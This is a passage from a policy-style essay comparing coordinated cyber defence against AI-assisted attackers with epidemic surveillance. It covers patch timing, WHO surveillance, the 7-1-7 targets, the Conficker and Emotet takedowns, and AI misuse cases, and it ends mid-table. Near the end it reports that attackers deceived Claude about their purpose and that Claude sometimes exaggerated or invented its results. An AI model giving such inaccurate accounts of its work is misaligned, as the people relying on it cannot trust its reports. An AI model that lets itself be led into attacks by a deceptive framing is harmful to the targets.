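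CrowdStrike sent out detection rules, the kind of quick protection that most helps defenders who are slow to patch. It checked the update with an automated tool that was itself faulty, then released it to every customer at once. Customers who had chosen to delay new versions of the program still received the update because their settings did not cover detection rules. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control over timing.

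A staged release is slower but safer. In the earlier model, an attacker works through 10,000 targets at 50 an hour. Suppose the defenders' supplier tries an update on 1% of them for an hour before sending it to the rest. The extra hour allows about 49 more break-ins, but if the update is faulty, 100 targets crash instead of 10,000. If a crash does as much harm as a break-in, the trial is worthwhile when more than about one update in 200 would crash the targets. Against an attacker who hits 1,000 targets an hour, it is worthwhile only when more than about one in ten would.

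The right delay therefore depends on how fast the attack is moving and how reliable the supplier's updates are. If nobody is exploiting a flaw, a day's trial adds very little risk. During a fast attack, the supplier may do better to send everyone an easily reversed measure, such as a block on one kind of request, while it tests the full patch.

### The organisations that fall behind

Murphy and Stone, whose British survey figures appeared earlier, call organisations *trailing-edge* if they rely on old software, have few security staff and install patches slowly. They contrast these with leading-edge companies such as Google, which can afford to search their own code with AI and fix what they find.

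Murphy and Stone argue that AI makes firms that trail in security worth attacking and lets attackers write exploits earlier, so a trailing firm that catches up with today's best defenders will still be too slow. These firms also gain the least from defensive AI, because they lack the staff and the habits to use it. A clinic that installs an AI tool for finding software flaws gets a longer list of repairs but still has nobody to make them. Firms tend to increase their security budgets only after a successful attack.

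Events in 2026 support the claim about speed. In tests, exploits now appear within hours of a patch, and attackers are using far more N-days, which work only against unpatched systems. Companies with strong engineering teams, such as Mozilla, have used AI to fix hundreds of flaws in their own products, while many volunteer maintainers have fallen behind.

The patching records fit the argument less well. Murphy and Stone blame firms that bet attackers will ignore them, but the organisations in Qualys's records patched 30% more instances before CISA listed the flaw in 2025 than in 2024, and the share they patched that early still fell from 16.6% to 12.1%. Even diligent defenders can fall behind if the number of flaws grows fast enough. Firms that neglect security are probably doing worse than these figures suggest, since they are unlikely to pay a company to scan their systems and so are probably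 underrepresented in the records.

Nobody has yet shown that attackers have moved towards small, badly defended victims. Google counts exploited flaws, not the organisations attacked through them. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches, and that most successful intrusions still began with basic human and organisational failures. Murphy and Stone could still be right, because those failures are most common in trailing organisations.

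The argument is strongest for hospitals, water utilities and town governments that run their own old systems, and weakest for firms that rent most of their software as a service, because a provider can use AI on those firms' behalf.

### Attempts to reach them

AI companies have tried to give defenders a head start by releasing their strongest models to trusted organisations first. Anthropic did this through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI did the same with its strongest cyber models. The developer checks who an applicant is and what it wants to do with the model, so that defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good one. CSIS reports that, by most assessments, China will match these models within a year, if it has not already, so the head start is short.

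Vetted access mostly helps organisations that can use a powerful model, and organisations that lag in security rarely can. A rural clinic may not know that an access programme exists, and would need an engineer to act on the model's findings. It would gain more if the maker of its records software had access, since one engineer there can fix a flaw for every clinic that uses the product. The clinic would still have to install the patch.

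OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, published in August 2026 with the support of other organisations, urges every organisation to treat security as urgently as an incident, and to use compensating controls where a patch would disrupt essential services. It asks governments to widen vetted access, particularly for suppliers of critical infrastructure, and to fund services that lack staff. It asks AI companies to provide money, training and hands-on help. It also proposes good measures of success, including how many organisations are protected and whether the fixes work. But the letter commits nobody to anything, and it contains no sums of money, deadlines or targets.

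A more practical attempt is the pilot that the Center for Internet Security (CIS) began with OpenAI in September. CIS runs the Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC) for American state and local governments. According to CIS's announcement, participants of varying size, region and experience use OpenAI's technology to find and confirm flaws, decide which matter most and help with repairs, and CIS will turn the lessons into guidance for others. Working through CIS is sensible because a town's technology officer is more likely to trust an organisation the town already belongs to than an unfamiliar AI company. To find out whether the AI helps, CIS could check whether participants install patches faster than similar governments outside the pilot. If they find more flaws but fix them no faster, they will just have a longer list of repairs, like the clinic.

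The pilot relies on MS-ISAC, a network that the federal government has stopped funding. The Department of Homeland Security had funded it for about two decades, in recent years through CISA, so thousands of local governments could use its services for free. In March 2025 CISA cut about $10 million from its funding for CIS, and at the end of September it let the remaining agreement expire. CISA said it would help local governments directly, through grants and its own free tools. MS-ISAC now depends on membership fees.

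Fees are a poor way to fund this kind of service. A small town that leaves to save money stops getting warnings, and the other members lose a place where someone might have noticed an attack first. Towns with the smallest budgets are the most likely to leave, and they probably also have the fewest security staff. Federal support for AI defence tools will not easily reach them if they have left the network that would distribute the tools.

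CSIS blames slow progress on a lack of money, urgency and expertise. It wants Congress to fund repairs in open-source software, small businesses and local utilities, and to require organisations to look for flaws and patch them, or at least reward them for doing so. It also wants technology companies to release some of their defensive tools as open source and lend experts to organisations with unusual systems. It concedes that protecting old industrial equipment will be expensive and sometimes require custom solutions, and notes that the best results from defensive AI so far come from pilots and controlled tests.

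A requirement without money could do harm, because a water utility with one technician might meet a patching deadline by neglecting its backups. Money alone may go unspent if managers still believe nobody will attack them. CSIS's proposal for federal purchasing partly avoids both problems. The government would set security standards for the software it buys, and also apply them to its contractors, six months after agreeing on the criteria. Suppliers that want federal business would have to improve their products, and many sell the same products to clinics and towns. Those customers would get safer software without applying to a programme or hiring anyone, although the standards would not help with the old systems they already own.

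## What epidemic surveillance shows

Public health agencies had to coordinate many independent defenders long before computer security firms did. When a new disease appears in a country, someone there has to notice it, tell other countries and share samples before anyone can make a vaccine. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, coordinates much of this work, but it cannot force a government to report an outbreak or punish a government for hiding one.

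### Looking for illness that nobody has reported

Many outbreaks come to light because a doctor notices something odd, which works badly for a new disease that looks like flu or malaria. *Sentinel clinics* therefore take swabs from some of their patients with fever and cough every week, whether or not anything seems wrong, and send them to a laboratory. If a new strain causes a share q of these illnesses and the clinics swab n patients, the chance of catching at least one case is

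1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Testing 200 swabs a week gives an 87% chance of detecting the strain in a given week if it causes one illness in 100, but only an 18% chance if it causes one in 1,000. Over four weeks, the chance of detecting the rarer strain rises to 55%.

Sewage testing covers more people for less money, because infected people shed some viruses even if they never feel ill. In 2013 Israel found wild poliovirus in routine sewage samples, although nobody had been paralysed. It vaccinated hundreds of thousands of children, and no cases of paralysis followed. But a sewage sample does not show who is infected, and the laboratory usually has to know which virus to look for.

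Neither kind of sensor benefits its operator much. Staff at a sentinel clinic take swabs that rarely change a patient's treatment and mostly benefit people elsewhere, so governments usually pay. Network telescopes and *honeypots* are similar sensors for computer defenders. A honeypot is a decoy computer with no legitimate users, so any login is suspicious. Suppose someone hides 20 decoy hospitals among the 400 real ones. An attacker who works through them in random order will break into about 19 real hospitals, on average, before reaching a decoy. No single hospital would pay for 20 decoys, but an ISAC or a government could.

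A sensor also has to identify what it detects. In 2026 Ebola spread unrecognised in the Democratic Republic of the Congo for weeks and probably months. The early dates below come from WHO (2026) and allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February | The outbreak probably begins, according to later genetic analysis. |
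| March 30 | A series of deaths begins to frighten people around Mongbwalu, a mining area. |
| April 24 | The first patient whom investigators later identified, a health worker, falls ill. |
| May 5 | WHO receives an alert about an unknown illness. |
| May 15 | A laboratory in Kinshasa identifies the Bundibugyo species of Ebola, and the government declares an outbreak. WHO counts 246 suspected cases. |
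| May 17 | WHO declares an international emergency. |
| October 6 | The country has recorded 8,728 confirmed cases and 4,205 deaths. |

The October figures are from WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Doctors mistook several early infections for more common diseases such as malaria. A provincial laboratory then ran the standard Ebola test on 20 samples, and all came back negative because that test detects a different species of the virus. The laboratory in Kinshasa later found the virus in eight samples. In *Known pathogen, unprepared system*, Nuzzo (2026) points out that tests for Bundibugyo existed but the health system did not use them in time, and recommends tests that recognise whole families of viruses. People who write detection rules for computer attacks also have to choose between rules that match one known attack and rules that match a whole family of attacks.

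People in Mongbwalu were worried in March, six weeks before the official declaration. But the Red Cross recorded this in a report it wrote on May 16, so their worry did not serve as a warning.

### From virus samples to a vaccine

The Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System (GISRS) has collected flu viruses since 1952. Its roughly 150 national laboratories, in more than 120 countries, test swabs from clinics and send a selection of viruses to a few specialised centres. These centres sequence the viruses' genes and check whether antibodies against the current vaccine still block them. Experts from the network then meet twice a year to recommend strains for the next season's vaccines, and manufacturers and regulators use these recommendations (WHO, 2026). They meet about six months before each hemisphere's flu season because making the doses takes that long.

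The network's choice of vaccine strains is a forecast, and it can be wrong. In the winter of 2014–15, the main strain changed after the experts had chosen, and the vaccine prevented only about a fifth of the flu cases that would have sent vaccinated Americans to a doctor. Even so, unlike most sharing of cyber warnings, the network turns samples from many places into one recommendation that every manufacturer can use, so a country that sends in a virus sample gets protection in return.

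WHO's flu surveillance depends on countries continuing to send viruses, and the United States has been pulling out. In February 2025, CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service at the University of Minnesota, reported that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had stopped sending flu data through WHO's usual channels but was still reporting human cases of new flu viruses, as a treaty requires. Public Citizen's *GLOBAL FLU SURVEILLANCE AND RESPONSE* (2025) warned that American disengagement could make vaccines less effective and slower to arrive. The United States completed its withdrawal from WHO in January 2026. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) says the country has stopped funding WHO, recalled its staff and begun to deal directly with other countries.

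It is unclear how much this has damaged GISRS. The Infectious Diseases Society of America, quoted in CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*, said the United States would no longer take part in the network. But a blog post (nims360, 2026) reported that American officials still expected to attend the meetings that choose the strains. WHO has kept to its timetable and chose the viruses for the 2027 southern hemisphere vaccines in September, according to CIDRAP's *WHO selects viruses for 2027 southern hemisphere flu shots*. The meetings can continue with fewer American samples, but the forecasts may get worse, and the decline would be hard to detect in any single year.

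### Official reports and a second source

The *International Health Regulations*, a treaty that took its present form in 2005, bind almost every country. A government that learns of an urgent health event has 48 hours to assess whether it is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade because of it. If at least two answers are yes, the government must tell WHO within 24 hours. Some diseases, including smallpox and new kinds of human flu, always require a report. WHO's director-general can declare an international emergency and issue recommendations, which countries can ignore. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records both steps for the Ebola outbreak.

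The older version of the treaty relied on governments to report outbreaks. In February 2003 a doctor asked on ProMED, an email service where specialists share and check news of outbreaks, whether anyone knew about deaths in the Chinese city of Guangzhou. The next day, China told WHO about the disease, later named SARS, which had been spreading for about three months. The 2005 treaty allows WHO to act on unofficial reports. WHO can ask a government to verify a report, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply. WHO also leads *Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources* (EIOS), a system that scans news sites and other public sources, including ProMED, for signs of outbreaks.

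The first days of COVID-19 tested both channels.

| Date | Unofficial channels | Official channels |
|---|---|---|
| December 30, 2019 | Doctors in Wuhan share a patient's laboratory result, the city's notices leak, and ProMED asks for information. | The city's health commission warns hospitals in internal notices. |
| December 31 | EIOS picks up the news. | The commission announces 27 cases on its website, where WHO's office in China finds the statement. |
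| January 1, 2020 | | WHO asks China to verify the reports. |
| January 3 | | China gives WHO its first details. |
| January 11 | A Chinese scientist publishes the virus's genetic sequence through a colleague in Australia. | |
| January 12 | | China shares sequences with WHO. |
| January 20 | | China confirms that the virus spreads between people. |

Unofficial channels revealed the outbreak only about a day before official ones, but they made it hard to deny. They were much less useful for finding out how dangerous it was. Outsiders needed hospital records to tell whether the virus passed easily between people, and that answer took almost three more weeks. China controlled the records, and WHO could only request them.

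The press served as the unofficial channel in the AI companies' test incidents of 2026. A standing service could fill this role more reliably by watching for unexplained outages, stolen data on sale and complaints from victims. It would also need something like WHO's right to ask for an answer within 24 hours. No organization has that right over AI companies worldwide.

An unofficial source needs steady funding too. In 2023 about 20 of ProMED's moderators suspended their work in a dispute over pay and the service's future. Governments around the world used its warnings, but none had to pay for the service.

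### Measuring each delay

In 2021 the health organisation Resolve to Save Lives proposed the *7-1-7 target*. Health workers should detect an outbreak within 7 days of its start and notify the responsible authority within 1 day. The authorities should then complete seven early actions, such as confirming the cause in a laboratory and treating patients safely, within another 7 days.

*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to 41 health events from 2018 to 2022 in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Officials who had worked on the events reconstructed the dates from records and listed what had slowed or helped them.

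| Stage | Events that met the target | Median time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect within 7 days | 54% | 6 days | 157 days |
| Notify within 1 day | 71% | 0 days | 24 days |
| Complete early response within 7 days | 49% | 8 days | 72 days |
| All three | 27% | | |

Most events missed at least one target, even though the medians look good. Six of 11 outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fever, a group of severe diseases such as Lassa fever, met all three targets, while none of the ten outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases did. The most common obstacle to detection was that health workers did not suspect the disease. Notification most often failed because whoever noticed the event did not tell the right authority, and responses were slow mainly because of a lack of money. When Nigeria set up a fund that could pay for investigations immediately, its median response time fell from six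 days to two.

The officials chose the events and judged their own performance, and some of the researchers worked for the organisation that had proposed the target. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how these countries perform in general. Thailand has since measured a much larger and less selective set of events. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers all 1,435 events that met the country's criteria between January 2024 and June 2025. Thai officials met the target for detection in 85% of events, for notification in 73% and for response in 83%. Half of the events met all three targets, close to the 52% expected if the three steps were independent (0.85 × 0.73 × 0.83).

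None of the events in Thai hotels met the full target. Hotels have a commercial reason to keep quiet about sick guests, but outbreaks there would also be harder to spot if guests fell ill only after they left.

AI defenders could use the same method, but not the same deadlines. An ISAC could record when each attack began, when somebody first detected it, when other members heard about it, and when they had protection. The median time for each stage would show which stages take longest.

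### What countries risk by sharing

In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to WHO's network. It had recorded more human deaths from the virus than any other country. It had learned that an Australian company was making a vaccine from an Indonesian sample that had passed through the network. Rich countries had already reserved much of the world's vaccine production for a pandemic, so Indonesia expected to supply the virus and get none of the vaccine. Because the country with the most cases had no reason to share samples, other countries could no longer track how the virus was changing.

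After four years of negotiation, WHO's members adopted the *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework* in 2011. Countries promise to share flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. Vaccine makers that receive them sign contracts with WHO and choose from a list of commitments, such as donating at least 10% of the vaccine they produce during a pandemic or selling at least 10% at affordable prices. Together, companies also pay about half of the network's running costs. The contracts give countries a reason to share, but no flu pandemic has occurred since 2011, so nobody knows whether the doses would arrive.

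Security companies sometimes put their customers in Indonesia's position by learning about attacks from the networks they guard, then selling the resulting protection at prices that small clinics may not be able to afford. A clinic that lets a company train a defensive AI on its network records could ask for the resulting detection rules in return. Automated Indicator Sharing has the reverse problem, since most of its members sent nothing. Contracts that provide protection in return for contributions could help in both cases.

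South Africa was punished for reporting a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, soon named Omicron, to WHO on November 24, 2021. Britain announced a ban on flights from southern Africa the next day, and the United States and others followed. Dutch laboratories later found the variant in samples taken before South Africa's report. The bans harmed South African tourism and, according to the country's scientists, delayed supplies of the chemicals they needed to study the variant. South Africa had found Omicron quickly because it had invested in genetic sequencing, and a country with worse laboratories might have avoided the bans for longer.

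The same thing happened in the Ebola outbreak of 2026. WHO advised every country to keep its borders open, because bans push travellers towards unmonitored crossings and hinder the response. CDC's *What Travelers Need to Know About Returning to the United States* (2026) describes an American order that took effect on May 18, three days after the official declaration, and barred certain non-citizens who had recently been in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Uganda or South Sudan. The order was to last 30 days, but CDC (2026) extended it again in August. Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026) lists restrictions by other governments and by airlines.

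Governments sometimes have good reason to close their borders, since a ban may delay the first imported case. The Congolese health minister called the bans discriminatory but admitted that his country's first response had been inadequate (The Washington Times, 2026). A ban can be a reaction to a poor response as well as to an honest report. But the next country deciding whether to report faces the same harm from a ban, whatever prompted the earlier ones.

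A second source changes that country's calculation. Suppose the country would lose 100 from a travel ban and gain 20 in aid if it reported honestly, for a net loss of 80. If it stays silent and outsiders find out, it loses 100 from the ban and another 20 because others no longer trust it. Leaving aside the harm from the disease itself, it expects to lose less by staying silent unless the chance of exposure is above two-thirds (80 ÷ 120). If other countries agree to milder restrictions that reduce the loss from 100 to 50, the threshold drops to 43% (30 ÷ 70). Services like ProMED therefore both find outbreaks and make hiding them less worthwhile. The same reasoning applies to a company deciding whether to admit a breach, which is one argument for protecting firms from liability when they do.

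### An agreement without its central bargain

After COVID-19, countries tried to extend the exchange in the PIP Framework to other diseases. WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which is meant to be legally binding, on May 20, 2025. Participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. But the negotiators left the detailed rules to an annex on *pathogen access and benefit-sharing*, and countries cannot sign the agreement until they adopt the annex.

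WHO member states had planned to finish the annex by May 2026 and did not. In October the United Nations General Assembly passed a declaration on pandemics, with only three votes against, that called on countries to conclude the talks (Cullinan, *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness* (2026)). After another two weeks of negotiation in November, the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026)). But the annex was still not finished, and the new target is May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)).

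Indonesia's old complaint is at the centre of the dispute. Nearly all the regional groups that spoke in September asked for contracts with manufacturers (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). African countries proposed a federated system in which countries or regions would keep control of their pathogens and data (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). A company that wanted access would need an agreement with the country or region and a contract with WHO to share the benefits. At the same meeting, Indonesia, speaking for a group of countries, said nobody wanted to depend on "charity" in the next pandemic.

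Critics of strict controls argue that manufacturers may get genetic sequences anyway, as they did when a scientist published the COVID-19 sequence without waiting for the government. Pakistan's delegate replied that countries will share faster if they can trace what happens to their data and see what they get in return. They could both be right, because a company needs only one copy of a sequence to start work on a vaccine but a steady supply of samples to keep it up to date. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that negotiators also have to decide whether to exclude influenza.

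The presidential order that began the United States' withdrawal from WHO also ended its part in the negotiations, CIDRAP reported. The talks about what vaccine makers should provide therefore don't include the United States, where several large vaccine makers are based.

Countries first agreed on a general duty to cooperate and left the terms for trading pathogen samples for vaccines until later, when each side had less reason to compromise. To avoid the same problem, a clearinghouse for AI defenders could settle who gets early access to fixes before it asks companies to disclose their unpatched flaws.

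### Where the comparison with disease fails

Flu viruses evolve to escape immunity, but they can't plan around WHO's reports the way attackers can plan around public warnings. Attackers can also check whether security products recognise a malicious file before using it, and they can choose when to attack. In 2021 a criminal group attacked the software company Kaseya on the Friday before the Fourth of July weekend, when many security staff were leaving work, and reached up to 1,500 businesses through Kaseya's product.

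The formula for sentinel clinics assumes that a disease is as likely to reach a patient at a sentinel clinic as anywhere else. But an attacker that knows which 20 hospitals are decoys will avoid them, so they will have no chance of detecting the attack. Defenders therefore have to hide their decoys and move them around, whereas a health ministry can publish a list of its clinics. Unlike the viruses that GISRS tracks, an attacker can also send false reports, perhaps thousands of them from AI agents, to hide a true one.

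The second difference is speed. Defenders who met the 7-1-7 target exactly would take 15 days to complete their response, while the attacker in the earlier model gets through all 10,000 targets in a little over eight days. Some attacks are far faster. In January 2003, the Slammer worm initially doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds and infected about 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. That is too little time for defenders to confer, so they have to agree in advance on what their systems may share and block automatically.

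Software patches are much easier to supply than vaccines. In January 2020 scientists at Moderna and the US government settled on the design of a COVID-19 vaccine two days after the virus's sequence became public. Testing the vaccine and winning emergency approval took another 11 months, and for a long time there were too few doses. Once a maintainer has tested a patch, another copy costs almost nothing, and giving one to a clinic in Jakarta does not take one from a clinic in Sydney. If vaccines could be copied this way, much of the dispute over the Pandemic Agreement would disappear. Agreements between AI defenders would instead have to share out computing power, early access to strong models and people who can install the fixes, all of which are scarce.

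### When the attack is biological

A biological attack planned with AI would combine the harder parts of defending against epidemics and cyberattacks. The attacker could read surveillance reports, choose a pathogen that the standard tests miss, and release it in several cities at once. Defenders would have to manufacture vaccines and persuade people to take them, whereas a software fix can simply be copied. Their main advantage is that a disease takes days or weeks to spread, which leaves more time to respond than a computer worm does.

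The first evidence of an attack would probably be scattered among organizations, and each piece could look harmless alone. An AI developer might notice a customer asking detailed questions about a virus, a company that makes DNA to order might receive an order for part of its genetic sequence, and a clinic might see a patient with an unusual fever. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement lets its members warn each other about models' biological capabilities, but DNA companies and clinics do not belong to it. The American law that protects companies that share warnings covers cyber threats, so it probably would not protect an AI developer that warned a DNA company about a suspicious customer.

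Sensors for such an attack would have to detect a pathogen before scientists have identified it, which Buterin's pocket air testers cannot do. One alternative is to read all the genetic material in a sewage sample and look for any sequence whose share keeps growing. Suppose a laboratory reads a billion fragments each week, and a new virus makes up one in a billion at first. If the virus's share doubles every week, the laboratory would expect to find about one fragment of it at first, 32 after five weeks and about 1,000 after ten. A health agency would then have to decide how much to publish. Other countries need the sequence to build tests, but the same data might help the attacker change the pathogen so that those tests miss it.

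## Acting together against an attacker

Patches and warnings protect targets, but they leave the attacker free to try again. If a hospital stops 95% of break-in attempts, an attacker who tries 50 times still has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Defenders can also try to stop the attacker by taking away its servers, accounts, money or freedom. Few defenders have the legal power to do this themselves, so they depend on the organisations that do.

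### Who may lawfully do what

| What to take away | Who may lawfully do it | How the attacker can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | The hosting company, under its contract with the customer, or police with a court order | Rent servers elsewhere |
| Domain names | The registries that manage endings such as .com, the registrars that sell names, or a court | Register new names |
| Accounts with an AI company | The company that runs the model | Open new accounts, steal someone else's, or run an open-weight model |
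| Computing power | The cloud company that rents it out, or governments through sanctions and export controls | Use hijacked machines or privately owned chips |
| Money | Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, often on the orders of a court or finance ministry | Move to a less strict exchange |
| Freedom | Police in a country where the attacker lives or travels | Stay where the police will not act |
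| Safety from foreign governments | Intelligence agencies and armed forces, on their government's orders | Rebuild, or retaliate |

Most of these measures only interrupt an attacker. If defenders take *t* hours to shut down a server and the attacker takes *s* hours to replace it, then

share of time the attacker is working = t / (t + s)

If taking down a server by court order takes 48 hours and the attacker needs six hours to set up a new one, the attacker has a working server 89% of the time. If the hosting company can take the server down in an hour, that falls to 14%. But if the attacker's AI can then set up a new server in ten minutes, it rises to 86%.

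Some attackers have already automated part of the work of avoiding detection. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malicious programs, and rewrote any that were recognised. Arresting attackers has a longer-lasting effect than blocking their programs, but police have to know who the attackers are and be able to reach them. Nobody could arrest an AI system that was acting alone, so defenders would have to find and shut down the computers it ran on.

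### The Conficker Working Group

In 2009 a group of volunteers spent months fighting a single opponent who kept adapting to what they did. The opponent controlled Conficker, a worm that spread through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had patched the flaw in October 2008, four weeks before the worm appeared, but Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. A year after its release, the worm was on somewhere between five and thirteen million machines, which formed a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers that wait for orders.

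Earlier botnets got their instructions from a few fixed domain names, which defenders had learned to block. The Conficker worm instead made each infected computer calculate a new list of 250 meaningless domain names every day and try to contact them. Its author could calculate the same list, and so needed to register only one of the names and leave instructions there. Researchers soon worked out the calculation too and were able to register the names first. Infected computers then contacted the researchers' servers, which showed how far the worm had spread.

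The dates below come from The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history that the Department of Homeland Security commissioned.

| Date | What the author did | What the defenders did |
|---|---|---|
| November 21, 2008 | Released the worm, which tried 250 names a day under five endings | Some researchers began registering names by hand |
| December 29 | Released a version that used eight endings and also spread through USB sticks | |
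| Late January to February 4, 2009 | | Microsoft asked a registry operator for help, and the core of the group met in Atlanta |
| February 12 | | Announced the group, with every name for the next ten days already registered |
| February 16 | Released a version that could receive updates without contacting a domain | |
| Late February and March | Released a version that would choose from 50,000 names a day, under more than 100 endings, from April 1 | Asked registries around the world to block the names |
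| March 10 and 17 | Upgraded more machines to the new version | Missed a name on each day |
| April 1 | The new version began looking for names | Blocked all of them |
| April 7–8 | Used direct links between infected machines to install a spam program and fake antivirus software | |

The names could have cost more than the group could afford. The security company FireEye had recently tried the same approach against another botnet, Srizbi, but couldn't afford to continue for more than about two weeks, and the criminals regained control. At an illustrative $10 a name, buying 250 names a day would cost about $900,000 a year, and buying 50,000 a day would cost more than $180 million, while the author needed to buy only one name. The group avoided most of this cost because ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, waived its fees, and most participating registrars charged nothing.

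Once the researchers had the list, blocking the names was technically fairly easy, but getting registries in more than 100 countries to agree in less than three weeks was harder. Some said they needed a court order before blocking a name that somebody already owned, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. China agreed quickly, but according to some analysts it took over names that already had owners without checking them first. The vast majority of registries eventually cooperated.

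Expanding the list to 50,000 names made it harder to block but also less efficient for the author. Each infected machine tried only 500 of the names, or 1%, so the author could reach only about 1% of the machines that day through a single missed name. If the group had blocked 99.9% of the list, 50 names would have stayed open, and an author who registered them all could have reached about 40% of the machines. Some members suspected that the long list was a decoy to exhaust them, and that the direct links between machines were the real danger. The April update used those links, which suggests that these members were at least partly right.

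The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the group that fought the botnet, and nearly all of them said the effort had kept its author from controlling most of it. They were judging their own work, and the author doesn't seem to have tried very hard to regain control, perhaps because of all the publicity. But the group did block several million domain names, and the author never used the botnet for a major attack.

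Members considered the cleanup of infected computers their biggest failure. Millions of computers still carried the Conficker worm, and the group had neither the authority nor the money to remove it. Nobody identified the worm's author. The group shared information with the US government but got little back, and one member described the government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". Most members had other jobs, so they were soon exhausted. Nobody could order a volunteer to double-check a list. One member thought another botnet, Zeus, grew so large because everyone was working on Conficker.

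The members recommended that future groups have two or three paid staff, a neutral place to store data, and agreed rules for using it. They also wanted a small leadership team and specialised subgroups from the start. By late March, at least 300 people were on their main mailing list, and some members worried that the worm's author was one of them.

### What police could add against Emotet

Emotet was a botnet whose operators gave other criminals access to the computers it had infected. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took control of its servers, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). They redirected the infected machines to police servers and seized the operators' backups. The operation took more than two years of coordinated work, according to an account quoted in Schneier's *Police Have Disrupted the Emotet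 Botnet* (2021).

Police also had the authority to act on victims' computers, which the Conficker volunteers had lacked. They sent the infected machines a file that disconnected them from the botnet. The US Justice Department, quoted in ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET*, explained that the file did not remove other malicious programs Emotet had already installed. Police still needed private help. SC Media reported that the security company Team Cymru helped block some servers the authorities could not legally seize.

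A researcher at the security company Kaspersky, quoted in The Record's *Global operation takes down part of Emotet, world's most dangerous malware*, called the operation possibly the most important botnet takedown in years. But Emotet returned in November 2021, when another botnet, TrickBot, began installing a new version of it. TrickBot had itself recovered after Microsoft and US Cyber Command each tried to disable it in October 2020. If every takedown took two years to prepare and kept the botnet down for ten months, the botnet would be running 71% of the time. Emotet's operators could rebuild because most of them were still free and they still had allies with working botnets.

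### Two cases involving AI

An attacker who uses a company's AI model has to send it requests, which the company can monitor. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude for espionage, and it believes the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a handful. Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The group had deceived Claude about the work's purpose. Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented its results, so the attackers had to check them.

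Anthropic could see one attacker working against many targets, while each target could see only the activity on its own network. Over ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation and closed accounts as it found them. It notified affected organisations where it judged this appropriate, and shared information with the authorities and other companies. The attacker in the earlier model would have reached every target before the investigation ended.

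Anthropic can see only how people use Claude. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, there would have been no account to watch or close, and no AI company could have warned the victims. The group would still have left traces in the networks it entered, and police or hosting companies could still have shut down servers it used. It might also have had to use a weaker model.

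Closing accounts has become less effective against determined attackers. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but some attackers now open new accounts automatically, and others steal access. In a case from Anthropic's September 2026 report, criminals used a key stolen from one victim to attack other organisations for about three weeks. An AI company that blocks a stolen key also cuts off the customer who owns it, who may be relying on the same model for defence.

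Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a May 2026 case in which criminals planned to use a zero-day exploit against many targets. The flaw let anyone with a valid password get past the second login check in a popular program for managing computers. Google's analysts were highly confident that AI had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. They based this on the code, which looked like a textbook example and included an invented severity score, rather than on monitoring a model. They did not believe the criminals had used Google's own model, Gemini.

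Google told the program's maintainer, which released a patch. Google claims only that its discovery "may have prevented" a large attack. This caution is reasonable because, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals' own mistakes had probably interfered with the exploit. Using an open-weight model would not have helped the criminals, because Google found the exploit itself and the patch blocks it whichever model wrote it. But the criminals could still look for another flaw, whereas Anthropic at least took away the tool its attackers were using.

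### Who can give the order at machine speed

In the hypothetical hospital attack, the server receiving the stolen data at 2:40 a.m. might belong to the attacker, or to a dental practice whose computer the attacker has hijacked. The hosting company has the right to disconnect it, but the employee who could authorize this is asleep. A court order might take two days, and an attacker who hits 50 targets an hour would reach 2,400 in that time.

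The hospitals, hosting companies and registries could agree in advance on the evidence they need, the actions they will take automatically, and who reviews them. The more harm a mistaken action could do to outsiders, and the harder it is to undo, the more authority it should require. One possible agreement would be:

| Action | Who might suffer from a mistake | Who approves it | How to reverse it |
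|---|---|---|---|
| Block an address on the hospital's own network | The hospital and those who contact it | The hospital's AI | Remove the block |
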